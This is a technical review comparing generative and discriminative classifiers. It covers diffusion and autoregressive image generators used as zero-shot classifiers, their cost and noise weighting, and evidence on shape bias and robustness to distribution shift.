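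Efron's advantage is a constant factor for a given separation, much smaller than the difference between log n and n. Ng and Jordan explain that Efron's version of discriminant analysis also estimates how every pair of features varies together, which can't be done properly with fewer than about n examples. Their own version assumes that the features are independent within each class, which lets it learn from fewer examples but can give it the wrong boundary.

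### Are there really two regimes?

Xue and Titterington (2008), in *Comment on “On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers”*, repeated the experiments on the same 15 datasets. They found two regimes in all eight continuous datasets when discriminant analysis assumed independent features, and in six when it did not. They found two regimes in only three of the seven discrete datasets.

They also simulated 16 datasets with two features each. When the data matched the generative model's assumptions, that model could be the best at every sample size, with no sign of logistic regression overtaking it. When the data badly violated the assumptions, as with strongly skewed distributions, logistic regression generally did better, and there was no convincing evidence that the generative model was ahead even on small samples. The crossover seems to require a generative model whose assumptions are wrong,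 but not so wrong that it does worse on small samples too.

Xue and Titterington conclude that there is no general rule for choosing between the two kinds of classifier. The choice depends on whether one has more confidence in the model of p(y|x) or the model of p(x,y). They also point out that a simple but wrong model may learn quickly because it is simple. As a parallel, they cite work by Perlich, Provost and Simonoff in which logistic regression did better than decision trees on small samples and worse on large ones. Both methods are discriminative, so a crossover of this kind is not in itself evidence of a generative advantage.

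In *Discriminative classification with generative features*, Terner, Petersen and Wang (2025) simulated two classes with 32 features, drawn from Gaussian and heavier-tailed distributions. As the tails became lighter, naive Bayes appeared to have a lower asymptotic error than logistic regression, the reverse of the expected order. This probably does not contradict Ng and Jordan, whose result applies only when both methods are limited to the same family of boundaries. The simulated classes differed in spread as well as in their centres, and naive Bayes can produce a curved boundary if it fits a separate distribution to each class, while logistic regression on the raw features can produce only a straight one.

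Terner and colleagues also proposed a hybrid that calculates each feature's contribution as naive Bayes does, then uses logistic regression to choose how much weight to give it. On three of seven real datasets, the hybrid had lower error than both parent methods, generally when the training set was larger. In the example with two feet, it could give each foot a weight of one half. That would remove the double counting and raise training accuracy from 85% to 90%. But the classifier would follow the background again, so its accuracy after the reversal would drop from 85% to 10%.

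### Features from pretrained networks

Ng and Jordan's proof covers two classes and a form of logistic regression that minimises errors directly, which is rarely practical. *Revisiting Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2023) extends the proof to any fixed number of classes and to the smooth loss that people use to train logistic regression. Under similar assumptions, naive Bayes still needs on the order of log n examples and logistic regression on the order of n, where n is the number of features. The extension also assumes that a linear classifier can do nearly as well as any other on the given features.

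That assumption is implausible for raw pixels but more reasonable for the features that a large neural network has extracted. Zheng and colleagues trained both classifiers on the outputs of seven pretrained vision networks, without modifying the networks, for two standard collections of small photographs, one with 10 classes and one with 100. Naive Bayes approached its asymptotic error faster in all 14 combinations of network and collection. A crossover appeared in only about half of them, including all six that used networks pretrained with class labels or captions. *Generative or Discriminative?* (Kasa, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) reports that the pattern also varies with the architecture and the training method in text classification.

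Zheng and colleagues conjecture that pretraining with labels or captions produces features that vary more within each class and differ more between classes, and that both effects should speed up naive Bayes. Their measurements fit this only loosely. The two networks with the highest minimum variance within classes had learned from images alone, and one network trained with labels had some of the least separated classes.

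These experiments also involve much less generative modelling than modelling whole photographs would, because naive Bayes models only the network's outputs for each class. If the network has discarded the shape of the feet and kept the background, neither classifier can recover that shape.

### More data can strengthen a shortcut

All of these comparisons measure accuracy on new examples from the training distribution. Ng and Jordan, and later Xue and Titterington, split each dataset at random, so any spurious feature was as useful in the test data as in training. Efron's excess error also assumes that the training and test distributions are the same. None of these results by itself predicts which classifier will do better when the background no longer matches the bird. In a simulation by Li and colleagues, a generative and a discriminative classifier were about equally accurate overall but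 differed widely on the minority groups.

Faster learning also doesn't imply more robustness. In the first example, with one record of the feet and one of the background, the feet have about a 23% chance of looking like the more reliable feature in a sample of 20 photographs. That chance falls to about 6% with 200 photographs and to zero with unlimited data. A method that learned the training distribution from fewer photographs would therefore come to rely on the background sooner.

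## How can an image generator be used as a classifier?

A generative classifier for photographs has to score whole images, not just a few features as a small naive Bayes model does. Most recent ones use a diffusion model, the kind of network used in image generators such as Stable Diffusion. During training, a program adds random noise to a captioned photograph, and the network learns to predict that noise from the noisy image and the caption. To produce a new picture, the network starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time.

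A diffusion classifier reuses the training task. The right caption should make the noise slightly easier to predict, so the classifier tries each candidate caption and picks the one with the lowest error. Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2023), in *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Zero-Shot Classifier*, set out the procedure for an image x:

1. Pick a noise level t between 1 and 1,000, and draw random noise ε with as many values as the image.
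2. Mix the two: x_t = √ᾱ_t x + √(1 − ᾱ_t) ε. The number ᾱ_t falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as t rises, so a low t leaves the image almost intact and a high t almost erases it.
3. Run the network on x_t once with each candidate caption, such as "a photo of a gull", and record the squared difference between the predicted noise and ε.
4. Repeat with other noise levels and samples, average the errors for each caption, and choose the lowest average.

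This method requires no further training. A text-to-image model accepts any list of class names, so it can serve as a zero-shot classifier, one that was not trained on those particular classes. Stable Diffusion compresses the image into a smaller array of numbers before adding noise, so it scores the compressed image rather than the original.

### A gull on the water

Here are invented errors for a photograph of a gull floating on a lake, with two noise samples at a low noise level and two at a high one:

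| Noise | "Gull" | "Duck" | "Crow" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low level, sample A | 61 | 63 | 66 |
| Low level, sample B | 48 | 51 | 52 |
| High level, sample C | 23 | 22 | 25 |
| High level, sample D | 14 | 12 | 13 |
| Average | 36.5 | 37.0 | 39.0 |

The classifier's output is "gull", by a small margin. The errors vary much more between noise samples (rows) than between classes (columns), so every class should be scored on the same noise. If "gull" had been scored only on sample A and "duck" only on sample B, "duck" would have won with an error of 51 against 61 for "gull", although "gull" fits better on both samples. Li and colleagues compare sharing the noise to a paired test in statistics. They found that the error for a fixed caption and noise level varied greatly between noise samples, while the difference between two captions was much steadier.

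The answer also depends on how much weight each noise level gets. At the high level, where little more than the picture's rough layout survives, "duck" fits this bird slightly better. If the high level had three times the weight of the low one, the averages would be 27.5 for "gull" and 27.0 for "duck", and the answer would change to "duck".

### From denoising error to likelihood

Bayes' rule calls for log p(x|y). A diffusion model cannot compute it directly, because that would mean adding up every path by which noise could turn into the image. Training works with a lower bound instead. Without one small term, which Li and colleagues drop, the bound is

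log p(x|y) ≥ C − Σ_t w_t E‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, y)‖²

Here ε_θ is the network's prediction, E is the average over noise samples, w_t is a weight for each noise level, and C is the same for every class. Because of the minus sign, the class with the lowest weighted error has the highest bound. (The corresponding formula in the 2025 paper on shortcut solutions by Li and colleagues lacks the minus sign, although the text correctly picks the lowest error.)

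Choosing the class with the lowest average error is not the same as choosing the one with the highest likelihood, because the bound may lie further below the true value for one class than for another. Diffusion classifiers also usually change the weights w_t derived from the bound. Many developers train with equal weights because the pictures look better, and Li and colleagues (2023) also classify with equal weights.

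The theoretically correct weights can even do worse. On ImageNet, a diffusion model trained on that dataset reached 77.5% accuracy with equal weights and 71.6% with the weights from the bound. Its noise predictions came from training with equal weights, which may have tilted the comparison. Clark and Jaini (2023), in *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models are Zero-Shot Classifiers*, compared four weightings on Caltech101, a collection of about a hundred kinds of object, using Stable Diffusion and Google's Imagen:

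| Weighting | Imagen | Stable Diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| From the likelihood bound | 62.0% | 71.9% |
| Equal weights on the noise error | 56.1% | 71.4% |
| Designed by hand | 68.9% | 73.0% |
| Learned from labelled examples | 70.2% | 73.1% |

Clark and Jaini chose a simple exponential curve for the hand-designed weighting, to resemble weights they had learned on another dataset. Imagen's accuracy varies by 14 points across the four rows, though the network is the same in each. Clark and Jaini explain that the first two weightings emphasise the lowest noise levels, where Imagen classifies poorly.

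Changing the weights also changes the probabilities. If exp(−error) is treated as the likelihood, the average errors in the gull example give "gull" 59%, "duck" 36% and "crow" 5%. Multiplying every error by ten would keep the same ranking but give "gull" over 99%. The scale is largely a matter of convention, since the bound sums over about 1,000 noise levels and the classifier takes an average. This weakens one attraction of generative classifiers, which is that they adjust easily to label shift. If ducks became twice as common as gulls, the answer would change to "duck" on the first scale but stay "gull" on the second. Clark and Jaini found that their raw scores did not give well-calibrated probabilities. The number of network runs needed to rule out the other classes was a better guide to confidence.

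### Origins, 2021 to 2023

The first strong results came from *Score-Based Generative Classifiers*, in which Zimmermann, Schott and colleagues (2021) trained a score-based model, a close relative of diffusion models, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They trained one network that takes the label as an input, because training a separate model for each class, as Schott and colleagues had done for handwritten digits, was unstable and led to overfitting. They computed the likelihood by following a differential equation from the image to pure noise instead of averaging denoising errors. The classifier reached 95.04% accuracy, against 95.42% for a comparable discriminative network and 92.90% for the best earlier generative classifier in their comparison. It also achieved good likelihoods, although earlier work had suggested that generative classifiers must give up likelihood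 to gain accuracy.

The generative classifier was not much more robust than the discriminative network, though. On images with common corruptions such as blur and noise, it scored 76.2% and the discriminative network 74.4%. When Zimmermann and colleagues left out the noise corruptions, which resemble what the model had learned to remove, it scored 75.7% and the discriminative network 80.2%. Standard adversarial attacks made it misclassify all 216 images tested. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that the digit classifier held up better because pixel distances are a useful measure of similarity for digits but not for natural photographs.

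In March 2023, Li and colleagues and Clark and Jaini independently turned pretrained text-to-image models into zero-shot classifiers. On ImageNet, Li and colleagues got 61.4% accuracy from Stable Diffusion, while Clark and Jaini got 61.9% from another version of Stable Diffusion and 62.7% from Imagen. For comparison, Li and colleagues report 58.2% for a small version of CLIP, a discriminative model that matches images to captions, and 76.8% for a large open-source version. These models differ in size and training data, so comparing their scores reveals little about the effect of generative versus discriminative training. But the results show that a model trained only to generate pictures contains a usable classifier. Training an ordinary network on pictures generated by Stable Diffusion was a much less effective way to get a classifier from it, with an accuracy of 18.9%.

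This method works only if the label affects the denoising. Imagen generates a picture of 64 by 64 pixels and then enlarges it with further diffusion models. Clark and Jaini got only 16.1% accuracy on ImageNet from the first of these enlarging models, because the small picture already determines most of the large one and the caption hardly matters.

### Cost and pruning

The network has to run once per class for every noise sample. For a dataset of 37 cat and dog breeds, 250 samples per breed would take 9,250 runs. Li and colleagues instead tried each breed on 25 samples, kept the five with the lowest errors, and gave those another 225 samples each, for 2,050 runs in total. That took 18 seconds per image on a consumer graphics card. An ImageNet picture, with 1,000 candidate classes, took about 1,000 seconds even with unlikely classes dropped early. At that rate, the 2,000 ImageNet pictures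 they tested would take about 23 days.

After at least 20 samples, Clark and Jaini's program uses a paired t-test to prune any class whose error is significantly higher than the lowest so far. In their tests, sharing the noise reduced the computation needed for classification by a factor of about 100, and pruning reduced it by a further factor of eight to ten. They still do not consider the method a practical classifier. *BiGain (2026)*, a method for compressing the data inside a diffusion model, also eliminates classes in stages because the computation still grows with the number of classes.

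A much faster method pairs the diffusion model with DINOv2, a separately trained image network. *A Simple and Efficient Baseline for Zero-Shot Generative Classification* (2024) reports that this cut the time to classify an ImageNet picture from about 1,000 seconds to 0.03 seconds and raised accuracy from 61.4% to 71.4%. Because the method relies on DINOv2's features, its accuracy is weaker evidence about what the diffusion model itself has learned.

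### Scoring an image token by token

Autoregressive image generators avoid the averaging over noise. They turn an image into a sequence of tokens, each a code from a fixed vocabulary, and predict each token from the ones before it. The log-likelihood is then a sum:

log p(x|y) = Σ_i log p(x_i | x_1, …, x_{i−1}, y)

Suppose an image has three tokens, with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.4 under "gull" and 0.4, 0.1 and 0.4 under "duck". The log-probabilities sum to −3.2 for "gull" and −4.1 for "duck", so the classifier chooses "gull". Because all the image's tokens are known in advance, the network can compute every token's probability in one pass per class. Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*, scored images this way with Parti, an autoregressive generator from Google.

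The computation required is still proportional to the number of classes, but some models can rule out unlikely classes with little computation. *Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier* (Chen, Inouye and Gao, 2025) uses a generator that represents an image first coarsely and then in finer detail. The five coarsest versions take up 55 of the image's 680 tokens, and these are often enough to rule out classes that look very different, such as a hen when the picture shows a fish. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the full method came within one percentage point of a diffusion classifier's accuracy while using 89 times less computation.

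The sum is exact for the tokens, but nearly identical pictures can have very different tokens. When Chen and colleagues slightly perturbed an image's internal representation, 69% of the tokens changed, while the reconstructed picture looked almost the same. They therefore combine the likelihoods of several perturbed copies, which reintroduces some sampling. Their best version is also fine-tuned to raise an image's likelihood under its own class and lower it under others, so its training is no longer purely generative. They did not find the robustness to distribution shift that others have reported for diffusion classifiers, which is a reason to doubt that this robustness comes from modelling p(x|y) alone.

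### How much the answer depends on the noise

Random noise makes the estimate of the average error uncertain, and taking more samples reduces that uncertainty. Taking more samples does not remove the effect of the chosen noise levels and weights, because that choice changes the quantity being estimated.

Wang and Chen (2025), in *Noise Matters*, tested Stable Diffusion as a classifier on ImageNet with the noise level fixed at 500. It classified 17.3% of pictures correctly using one random noise sample per picture and 25.9% using five, but the extra samples raised the computing time from about 31 to 153 hours on 32 graphics cards. Wang and Chen then used labelled examples to learn a better noise pattern for the dataset, along with a small network that adjusts it to each picture. With 16 examples per class, accuracy reached 29.1% using one noise pattern per picture. The diffusion model did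 not change, so the gain came from discriminative training of the noise.

Jeong, Uselis and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Classifiers Understand Compositionality, but Conditions Apply*, tested three versions of Stable Diffusion on matching images to captions that differ in an object, colour, position or number. The newest version, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, was the most sensitive to how noise levels were weighted. On some tasks with pictures from an older version, more than half of the noise levels gave zero accuracy when used alone. Using the weighting from the model's own training, accuracy never exceeded 11% on pictures from other versions, so the training objective is not always a reliable guide to scoring.

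Jeong and colleagues illustrate the problem by adding noise to a picture of a parking meter and a teddy bear and having the model restore it under either a correct or an incorrect caption. With little noise, the model restored the same picture under either caption. With a lot of noise, it followed the caption but lost the original picture. Only an intermediate range of noise was useful for telling the captions apart.

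Learning the weights from 5% of each target dataset raised the new model's accuracy from 63% to 98% on a test of which attribute belongs to which object, and from 30% to 42% on a test of spatial relations. The two older models gained little. The best weights differed between tasks, and finding them required labelled examples from the same dataset the classifier would be tested on, which someone facing an unknown distribution shift would not have.

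Other details of the procedure can matter as much. Shrinking the pictures first lowered the new model's accuracy at counting objects in its own images from 96% to 58%. Using 100 noise levels instead of 30 raised its accuracy on colours in an older model's images from 86% to 95%.

The weighting of noise levels complicates any test of whether diffusion classifiers take fewer shortcuts. In the gull example, giving the high noise level more weight changed the label from gull to duck, though the model itself was the same. The weighting could likewise make a classifier depend more or less on the background. Jaini and colleagues suggest that their weighting is one reason Imagen did badly on images filtered to leave only fine detail.

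Researchers have not settled on one set of noise levels. *Cross-fluctuation phase transitions reveal sampling dynamics in diffusion models* (2025) uses a different range for each class. *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (2026) spreads 50 levels evenly over the whole range for most tasks, but uses only levels 800 to 999 for tasks about attributes.

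## Why do diffusion classifiers favour shape over texture?

Some test images combine the outline of one object with the surface of another, such as a bottle with the texture of a bear. Most discriminative classifiers label this image "bear", based on its texture, while people nearly always say "bottle". Clark and Jaini found that misleading textures had little effect on Imagen and Stable Diffusion. Jaini and colleagues then compared generative classifiers, discriminative classifiers and people much more broadly.

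They turned Imagen, Stable Diffusion and Parti into classifiers with the scoring methods described earlier, using the prompt "A bad photo of a ..." for every class. They compared these with 52 discriminative models from a public toolbox, CLIP, and three versions of ViT-22B, a vision network with 22 billion parameters. The toolbox has 17 sets of altered images. Five contain sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, pictures restyled as paintings, and the images with conflicting shape and texture. The other twelve contain photographs distorted to varying degrees, for example by blurring, rotation or added noise. The toolbox also includes 85,120 answers from 90 people, who saw each image in a laboratory for a fifth of a second before choosing one of 16 categories.

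### Three measures of likeness to people

Shape bias uses only the answers that match either the shape or the texture of a conflicting image:

shape bias = N_shape / (N_shape + N_texture)

Suppose a classifier sees 1,200 such images and names the shape in 240, the texture in 760 and something else in 200. Its shape bias is 240/1,000, or 24%. The images are then blurred until most textures are unrecognisable, and the classifier names the shape in 240, the texture in 60 and something else in 900. Its shape bias is now 240/300, or 80%, although it names no more shapes correctly than before. Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, likewise warn that a model can score high by getting a few shapes right and giving nonsense answers for the other images.

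Error consistency measures how far a model and a person err on the same images. If p_obs is the share of images on which both are right or both are wrong, and p_exp is the share expected by chance, then

κ = (p_obs − p_exp) / (1 − p_exp)

Two observers who are each right 70% of the time would agree on 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of images by chance. If they actually agree on 75%, κ is 0.17/0.42, or about 0.40.

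The remaining measure is plain accuracy, averaged over the 17 altered datasets. The human averages below come from Wolff and colleagues, and the other figures from Jaini and colleagues.

| Classifier | Shape bias | Accuracy on altered images | Error consistency with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96% | 72% | 0.43 |
| Imagen | 99% | 71% | 0.31 |
| Stable Diffusion | 93% | 69% | 0.26 |
| Parti | 92% | 58% | 0.23 |
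| ViT-22B | 87% | 80% | 0.26 |
| CLIP, one prompt | 80% | 55% | 0.26 |
| CLIP, 80 prompts | 57% | 71% | 0.28 |
| ViT-L | 42% | 73% | 0.21 |
| ResNet-50 | 21% | 56% | 0.21 |
| ResNet-50, noise in training | 57% | 57% | 0.24 |
| ResNet-50, noise in training and testing | 78% | 43% | 0.18 |

Individual people had shape biases between 92% and 99%, so all three generators fall within the human range. The generators differ more on the other two measures. Parti's accuracy on altered images is close to that of an ordinary ResNet-50. Imagen is the only one of the three whose errors match people's more closely than those of every discriminative model. Stable Diffusion's errors match people's slightly less closely than those of CLIP with 80 prompts.

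Error consistency also depends on accuracy. A classifier that made no errors would agree with people on the 72% of images they get right, but this is the agreement expected by chance, so its κ would be zero. Imagen's accuracy is 71%, almost the same as people's, while ViT-22B's is 80%. This difference may explain part of Imagen's lead in error consistency.

All three generators did much worse than people on rotated images. They also had trouble generating an upside-down dog on request, which suggests that they lack a good model of rotated objects. Imagen also did badly on high-pass images, which keep only fine detail. Jaini and colleagues blame the weighting, which is puzzling because the weighting favours low noise levels, where fine detail survives best. A simpler explanation may be that Imagen works on images of 64 by 64 pixels, and shrinking a high-pass image to that size removes most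 of what it contains. Stable Diffusion and Parti, which received larger images, did better.

Jaini and colleagues also report that generators share some human visual illusions. Given the drawing that can be seen as a duck or a rabbit, the models reconstructed a left-facing duck or a right-facing rabbit, depending on the prompt. The evidence is four pictures judged by eye. Muse, one of the generators that passed this test, performed at about chance as a classifier, so success on illusions is weak evidence about how a model classifies.

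### Noise hides fine detail first

Jaini and colleagues suspected that the high shape bias came from the noise in diffusion training. Their explanation relies on spatial frequency, the number of light-dark cycles that fit across an image. Outlines consist largely of low frequencies, while textures such as fur and feathers consist largely of high ones. In natural photographs, power falls roughly with the square of the frequency, so a pattern with 40 cycles has about a hundredth of the power of one with 4. Random pixel noise has the same power at every frequency. If the noise is as strong as the 40-cycle pattern, the 4-cycle pattern still has about 100 times the power of the noise. Outlines are therefore more reliable than textures for a network that has to recognise objects through such noise.

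Across 60 models, accuracy on blurred images correlated with shape bias (r = 0.59), as this account predicts. To test for a causal effect, Jaini and colleagues trained an ordinary ResNet-50 on ImageNet images with diffusion-style noise added. Because the noise made the task harder, they used 300 passes through the data instead of the usual 90. The network was still discriminative and learned only to predict labels.

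Its shape bias rose from 21% to 57%, with almost no change in accuracy on the altered images. This is good evidence that noise in training can shift a classifier from texture to shape. Adding noise to the test images as well raised shape bias to 78%, but accuracy fell to 43% and error consistency to 0.18, below that of the ordinary ResNet-50. The second increase is weaker evidence because noise at test time hides textures from the classifier, so shape bias can rise for the same reason as in the blurring example.

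### Blurring the input of a discriminative model

Wolff and colleagues propose another explanation for Imagen's results, which is the shrinking of every image to 64 by 64 pixels. Shrinking removes fine detail much as blurring does. They applied both treatments to the test images of a large OpenCLIP model, an open-source version of CLIP, without retraining it:

| Classifier | Shape bias | Accuracy on altered images | Error consistency |
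|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP | 60% | 78% | 0.28 |
| OpenCLIP, images shrunk to 64 × 64 | 91% | 75% | 0.35 |
| OpenCLIP, images blurred | 96% | 72% | 0.37 |
| Imagen | 99% | 71% | 0.31 |

With blurred images, a discriminative model matched the human shape bias and exceeded Imagen's error consistency. A standard ResNet-101 with no special training reached a shape bias of 80% on blurred images, slightly more than the noise-trained ResNet-50. Wolff and colleagues also optimised a filter to bring OpenCLIP's errors as close as possible to people's. The resulting filter also passed mostly low frequencies, and it raised error consistency only slightly further, to 0.38.

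They connect this to the conditions of the experiment. People who see an image for a fifth of a second are not very sensitive to fine detail, and the best blur roughly matches that limit. On this account, Imagen resembled people partly because both received degraded images.

Blurring lowered accuracy from 78% to 72%, the human level, which by itself makes a higher error consistency possible. The shrinking explanation also applies only to Imagen. Jaini and colleagues gave Stable Diffusion 512 × 512 pixel images and Parti 256 × 256 pixel images, so shrinking cannot account for their shape biases of 93% and 92%. Stable Diffusion's compression step might still discard some texture, and the model did train on noise.

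### Parti never learned to remove noise

Parti is the main difficulty for an explanation based on diffusion noise. It is autoregressive and has no denoising step, yet its shape bias is only one point below Stable Diffusion's, so something other than denoising must be able to produce a high shape bias.

Training data is one possible explanation. ViT-22B was trained discriminatively on about four billion images and still has a shape bias of 87%. CLIP, trained on images and captions from the web, reaches 80% with one prompt. A ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet reaches 21%. Most of the gap in shape bias between that ResNet-50 and Parti can therefore be closed without modelling p(x|y), though these networks also differ in size and architecture.

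The choice of prompts also has a large effect. With the same network and images, CLIP's shape bias falls from 80% with one prompt to 57% when it averages over 80 prompts, while its accuracy on altered images rises from 55% to 71%. Each generator used only one prompt, so the fairer comparison is with CLIP's 80%, which reduces Imagen's lead from 42 points to 19 and Parti's from 35 to 12.

The effect of the text encoder is harder to assess. Stable Diffusion took its encoder from CLIP, while Imagen uses a language model trained only on text. Both diffusion models have a high shape bias, so neither encoder is necessary for it, but having a good text encoder might be. Jaini and colleagues acknowledge that their models differ in size, resolution, data and text encoder, which makes it impossible to attribute the results to a single factor.

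Jaini and colleagues also tested two image-captioning models trained on nine billion image-text pairs. These had a higher shape bias than most discriminative models but a lower one than the text-to-image generators. Jaini and colleagues suggest that various kinds of generative modelling may increase shape bias. But a captioning model learns the probability of text given an image, just as a discriminative classifier learns p(y|x), the probability of a label given an image, so these results are not evidence that modelling p(x|y) makes a classifier prefer shape.

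In *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026) give better evidence that the training objective affects shape bias. They trained a network to use its class scores both to classify images and to model how probable an image is. They varied how much each task counted in training while keeping the architecture and the data (ImageNet) fixed. Shape bias rose steadily with the weight on the generative task, reaching about 70% in the best mixed models. They left out the purely generative network because it had not learned to categorise.

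Chang Ortega and colleagues argue that local texture is often enough to predict a label, whereas a model of whole images has to give high probability to coherent images, and coherence depends largely on shape. Their networks did not learn to remove diffusion noise, so the result counts against an explanation that relies on denoising alone. Fine detail may still be involved, because when they adjusted images with conflicting shape and texture step by step to make them more probable under the more generative networks, the fine texture faded and the shape remained. The generative task was to model p(x), the probability of an image regardless of its class, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of modelling images given their labels.

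### Diffusion models trained only on ImageNet

Training diffusion and discriminative classifiers on the same labelled images removes the differences in web data and text encoders. Li and colleagues (2023) did this with DiT, a diffusion model trained only on ImageNet, with class numbers instead of captions. They used three shifted test sets: ImageNetV2, a re-collected version of the original test set; ImageNet-A, photographs selected because a ResNet-50 got them wrong; and ObjectNet, photographs of everyday objects at unusual angles and in unusual places.

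| Classifier | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ImageNetV2 | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.7% | 0.0% | 63.2% | 36.4% |
| ResNet-101 | 77.7% | 4.7% | 65.5% | 39.1% |
| ViT-L/32 | 77.9% | 11.9% | 64.4% | 32.1% |
| ViT-B/16 | 81.2% | 20.8% | 69.6% | 39.9% |
| Diffusion, 256 × 256 pixels | 77.5% | 20.0% | 64.6% | 32.1% |
| Diffusion, 512 × 512 pixels | 79.1% | 30.2% | 66.7% | 33.9% |

On ImageNet-A, the diffusion classifier was 15 to 25 points more accurate than the trend among discriminative models predicts. Li and colleagues believed this was the first substantial effective robustness that anyone had achieved without extra training data. In their 2025 paper on shortcut solutions, they treat it as a sign that generative classifiers may have fundamentally different inductive biases, meaning that they tend to learn different rules from the same data.

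The diffusion classifier showed effective robustness only on ImageNet-A, not on ImageNetV2 or ObjectNet. ImageNet-A is made up of images that a ResNet-50 misclassified, and Li and colleagues point out that a diffusion model may do well on it because its errors are less like a ResNet-50's than other networks' errors are. Doubling the width and height of the images raised the diffusion classifier's accuracy on ImageNet-A by ten points, and at the lower resolution it did slightly worse than ViT-B/16. Of the three datasets, ObjectNet comes closest to testing whether misleading surroundings affect a classifier, and even the higher-resolution diffusion classifier scored five points below a ResNet-101 on it.

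### Sketches and autoregressive models

Chen and colleagues added an autoregressive generator to the comparison, also trained only on ImageNet. They also tested the classifiers on a set of sketches and on ImageNet-R, which contains renditions such as paintings and cartoons. The accuracies below are higher than in the previous table because the classifiers choose among only about 100 classes.

| Classifier | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-R | Sketches | ObjectNet | ImageNet-A |
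|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 91.9% | 83.4% | 44.0% | 45.5% | 34.7% | 2.0% |
| ResNet-101 | 92.1% | 84.8% | 44.6% | 50.3% | 37.0% | 6.8% |
| ViT-L/32 | 91.9% | 83.9% | 51.3% | 55.2% | 30.4% | 14.4% |
| ViT-B/16 | 94.2% | 86.9% | 52.5% | 52.0% | 36.3% | 21.7% |
| Diffusion (DiT) | 90.3% | 80.6% | 38.3% | 53.7% | 29.4% | 16.2% |
| Autoregressive, plain | 83.3% | 71.9% | 30.6% | 36.0% | 19.5% | 10.3% |
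| Autoregressive, full method | 89.3% | 79.3% | 33.1% | 34.0% | 24.5% | 10.0% |
| MeanFlow | 50.3% | 44.0% | 4.5% | 3.9% | 10.3% | 4.8% |

A discriminative model scores highest on every test. The diffusion classifier comes close on sketches, where only ViT-L/32 beats it. The full autoregressive method trails the diffusion classifier by only one point on ordinary photographs but by almost 20 on sketches. It beats the ResNets on ImageNet-A but has no noticeable advantage on the other tests. Chen and colleagues infer that the diffusion classifier's robustness to sketches probably comes from denoising training rather than from the generative objective.

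The results on the shifted datasets come from only ten images per class, mostly the first ten files in alphabetical order, a limit set to save computing time. That makes 1,000 sketches, so an accuracy of 53.7% has a margin of error of about three points either way. The diffusion classifier's lead of 1.7 points over ViT-B/16 could easily be chance, but the gap of almost 20 points between it and the autoregressive classifier is too large for that.

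That gap shows that a generative objective alone does not make a classifier robust to sketches. It is weaker evidence that denoising is responsible, because the two generators also differ in architecture and in how they represent an image. The MeanFlow result in the last row of the table also casts doubt on that claim. MeanFlow learns from mixtures of images and noise too, although it predicts a direction of change instead of the noise itself, and it classified only 3.9% of sketches correctly. Chen and colleagues suggest that its training makes its error estimates less precise, which also lowers its accuracy on ordinary photographs. Zimmermann and colleagues' score-based classifier also learned by denoising, and it was less accurate than a discriminative network on corruptions other than noise.

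The diffusion classifier did worse on ImageNet-R, which contains renditions such as paintings and cartoons, than all seven discriminative models that Chen and colleagues tested, including a ResNet-18. This result does not fit a simple preference for shape either. Paintings and cartoons change an object's surface but largely keep its outline, so a classifier that relied on shape should do well on them.

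### Fine-tuning and model size

The full autoregressive method adds two steps described earlier, smoothing over perturbed copies of an image and fine-tuning to separate the classes. Chen and colleagues tested the steps separately, here without ruling out unlikely classes early:

| Version | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-R | Sketches | ObjectNet | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 83.3% | 71.9% | 30.6% | 36.0% | 19.5% | 10.3% |
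| Smoothing | 88.3% | 77.1% | 33.6% | 40.4% | 24.8% | 11.0% |
| Fine-tuning | 88.7% | 80.3% | 34.5% | 34.8% | 25.8% | 9.9% |
| Both | 89.7% | 81.2% | 33.9% | 36.0% | 26.7% | 10.9% |

Smoothing helped on every dataset. Fine-tuning alone helped on photographs similar to the training data, and its small losses on sketches and ImageNet-A are within the margin of error. Adding fine-tuning to smoothing caused a clearer loss on sketches, where accuracy fell from 40.4% to 36.0%. *Revisiting Autoregressive Models for Generative Image Classification* (2026) reports a similar trade-off. Chen and colleagues' method scored 71.9% on the full ImageNet test, against 65.6% for the plain classifier, but it was less accurate on three of five shifted test sets.

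Chen and colleagues also mapped which parts of an image support a label. For each token, they calculated

log [ p(token | earlier tokens, y) / p(token | earlier tokens) ]

which is large where knowing the class makes the token easier to predict. After fine-tuning, the maps concentrated more on the object, as when a snake's head rather than the green leaves around it supported the label "green mamba". Accuracy on sketches did not improve with this focus. Looking at the right part of a photograph evidently does not guarantee that a classifier uses features that survive in a drawing.

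A better generator can be a worse classifier. As Chen and colleagues moved from the smallest version of the plain generator to the largest, a standard measure of image quality improved from 12.0 to 5.3 (lower is better), but classification accuracy fell from 83.3% to 65.0%. They explain that a larger network can predict an image's details from its coarser versions, even when given the wrong label. For example, a small network might give a token a probability of 0.4 under the right class and 0.2 under the wrong one, while a large network gives it 0.9 and 0.8. The large network predicts the token better in both cases, but the ratio used to tell the classes apart drops from 2 to about 1.1. Fine-tuning improved accuracy at every size, but larger versions were still less accurate.

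Autoregressive models did share one advantage of diffusion models, the ability to learn new classes without forgetting old ones. In a small test, a ResNet-50 trained on five classes and then on five others scored 0% on the first five afterwards. Generative classifiers averaged 76% to 77% over both groups. Chen and colleagues had trained a separate generator for each group, so the second round of training had nothing to overwrite.

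### Shape is not the same as cause

Even a reliable preference for shape would not show that a classifier follows cause and effect. On the anticausal view, an animal's species determines both its outline and its coat, so both are effects of the label and either can be a core feature. For example, a leopard and a lioness have similar outlines, but the leopard's spots distinguish them. Ignoring texture in this case would make a classifier less like a human observer without making it more causal.

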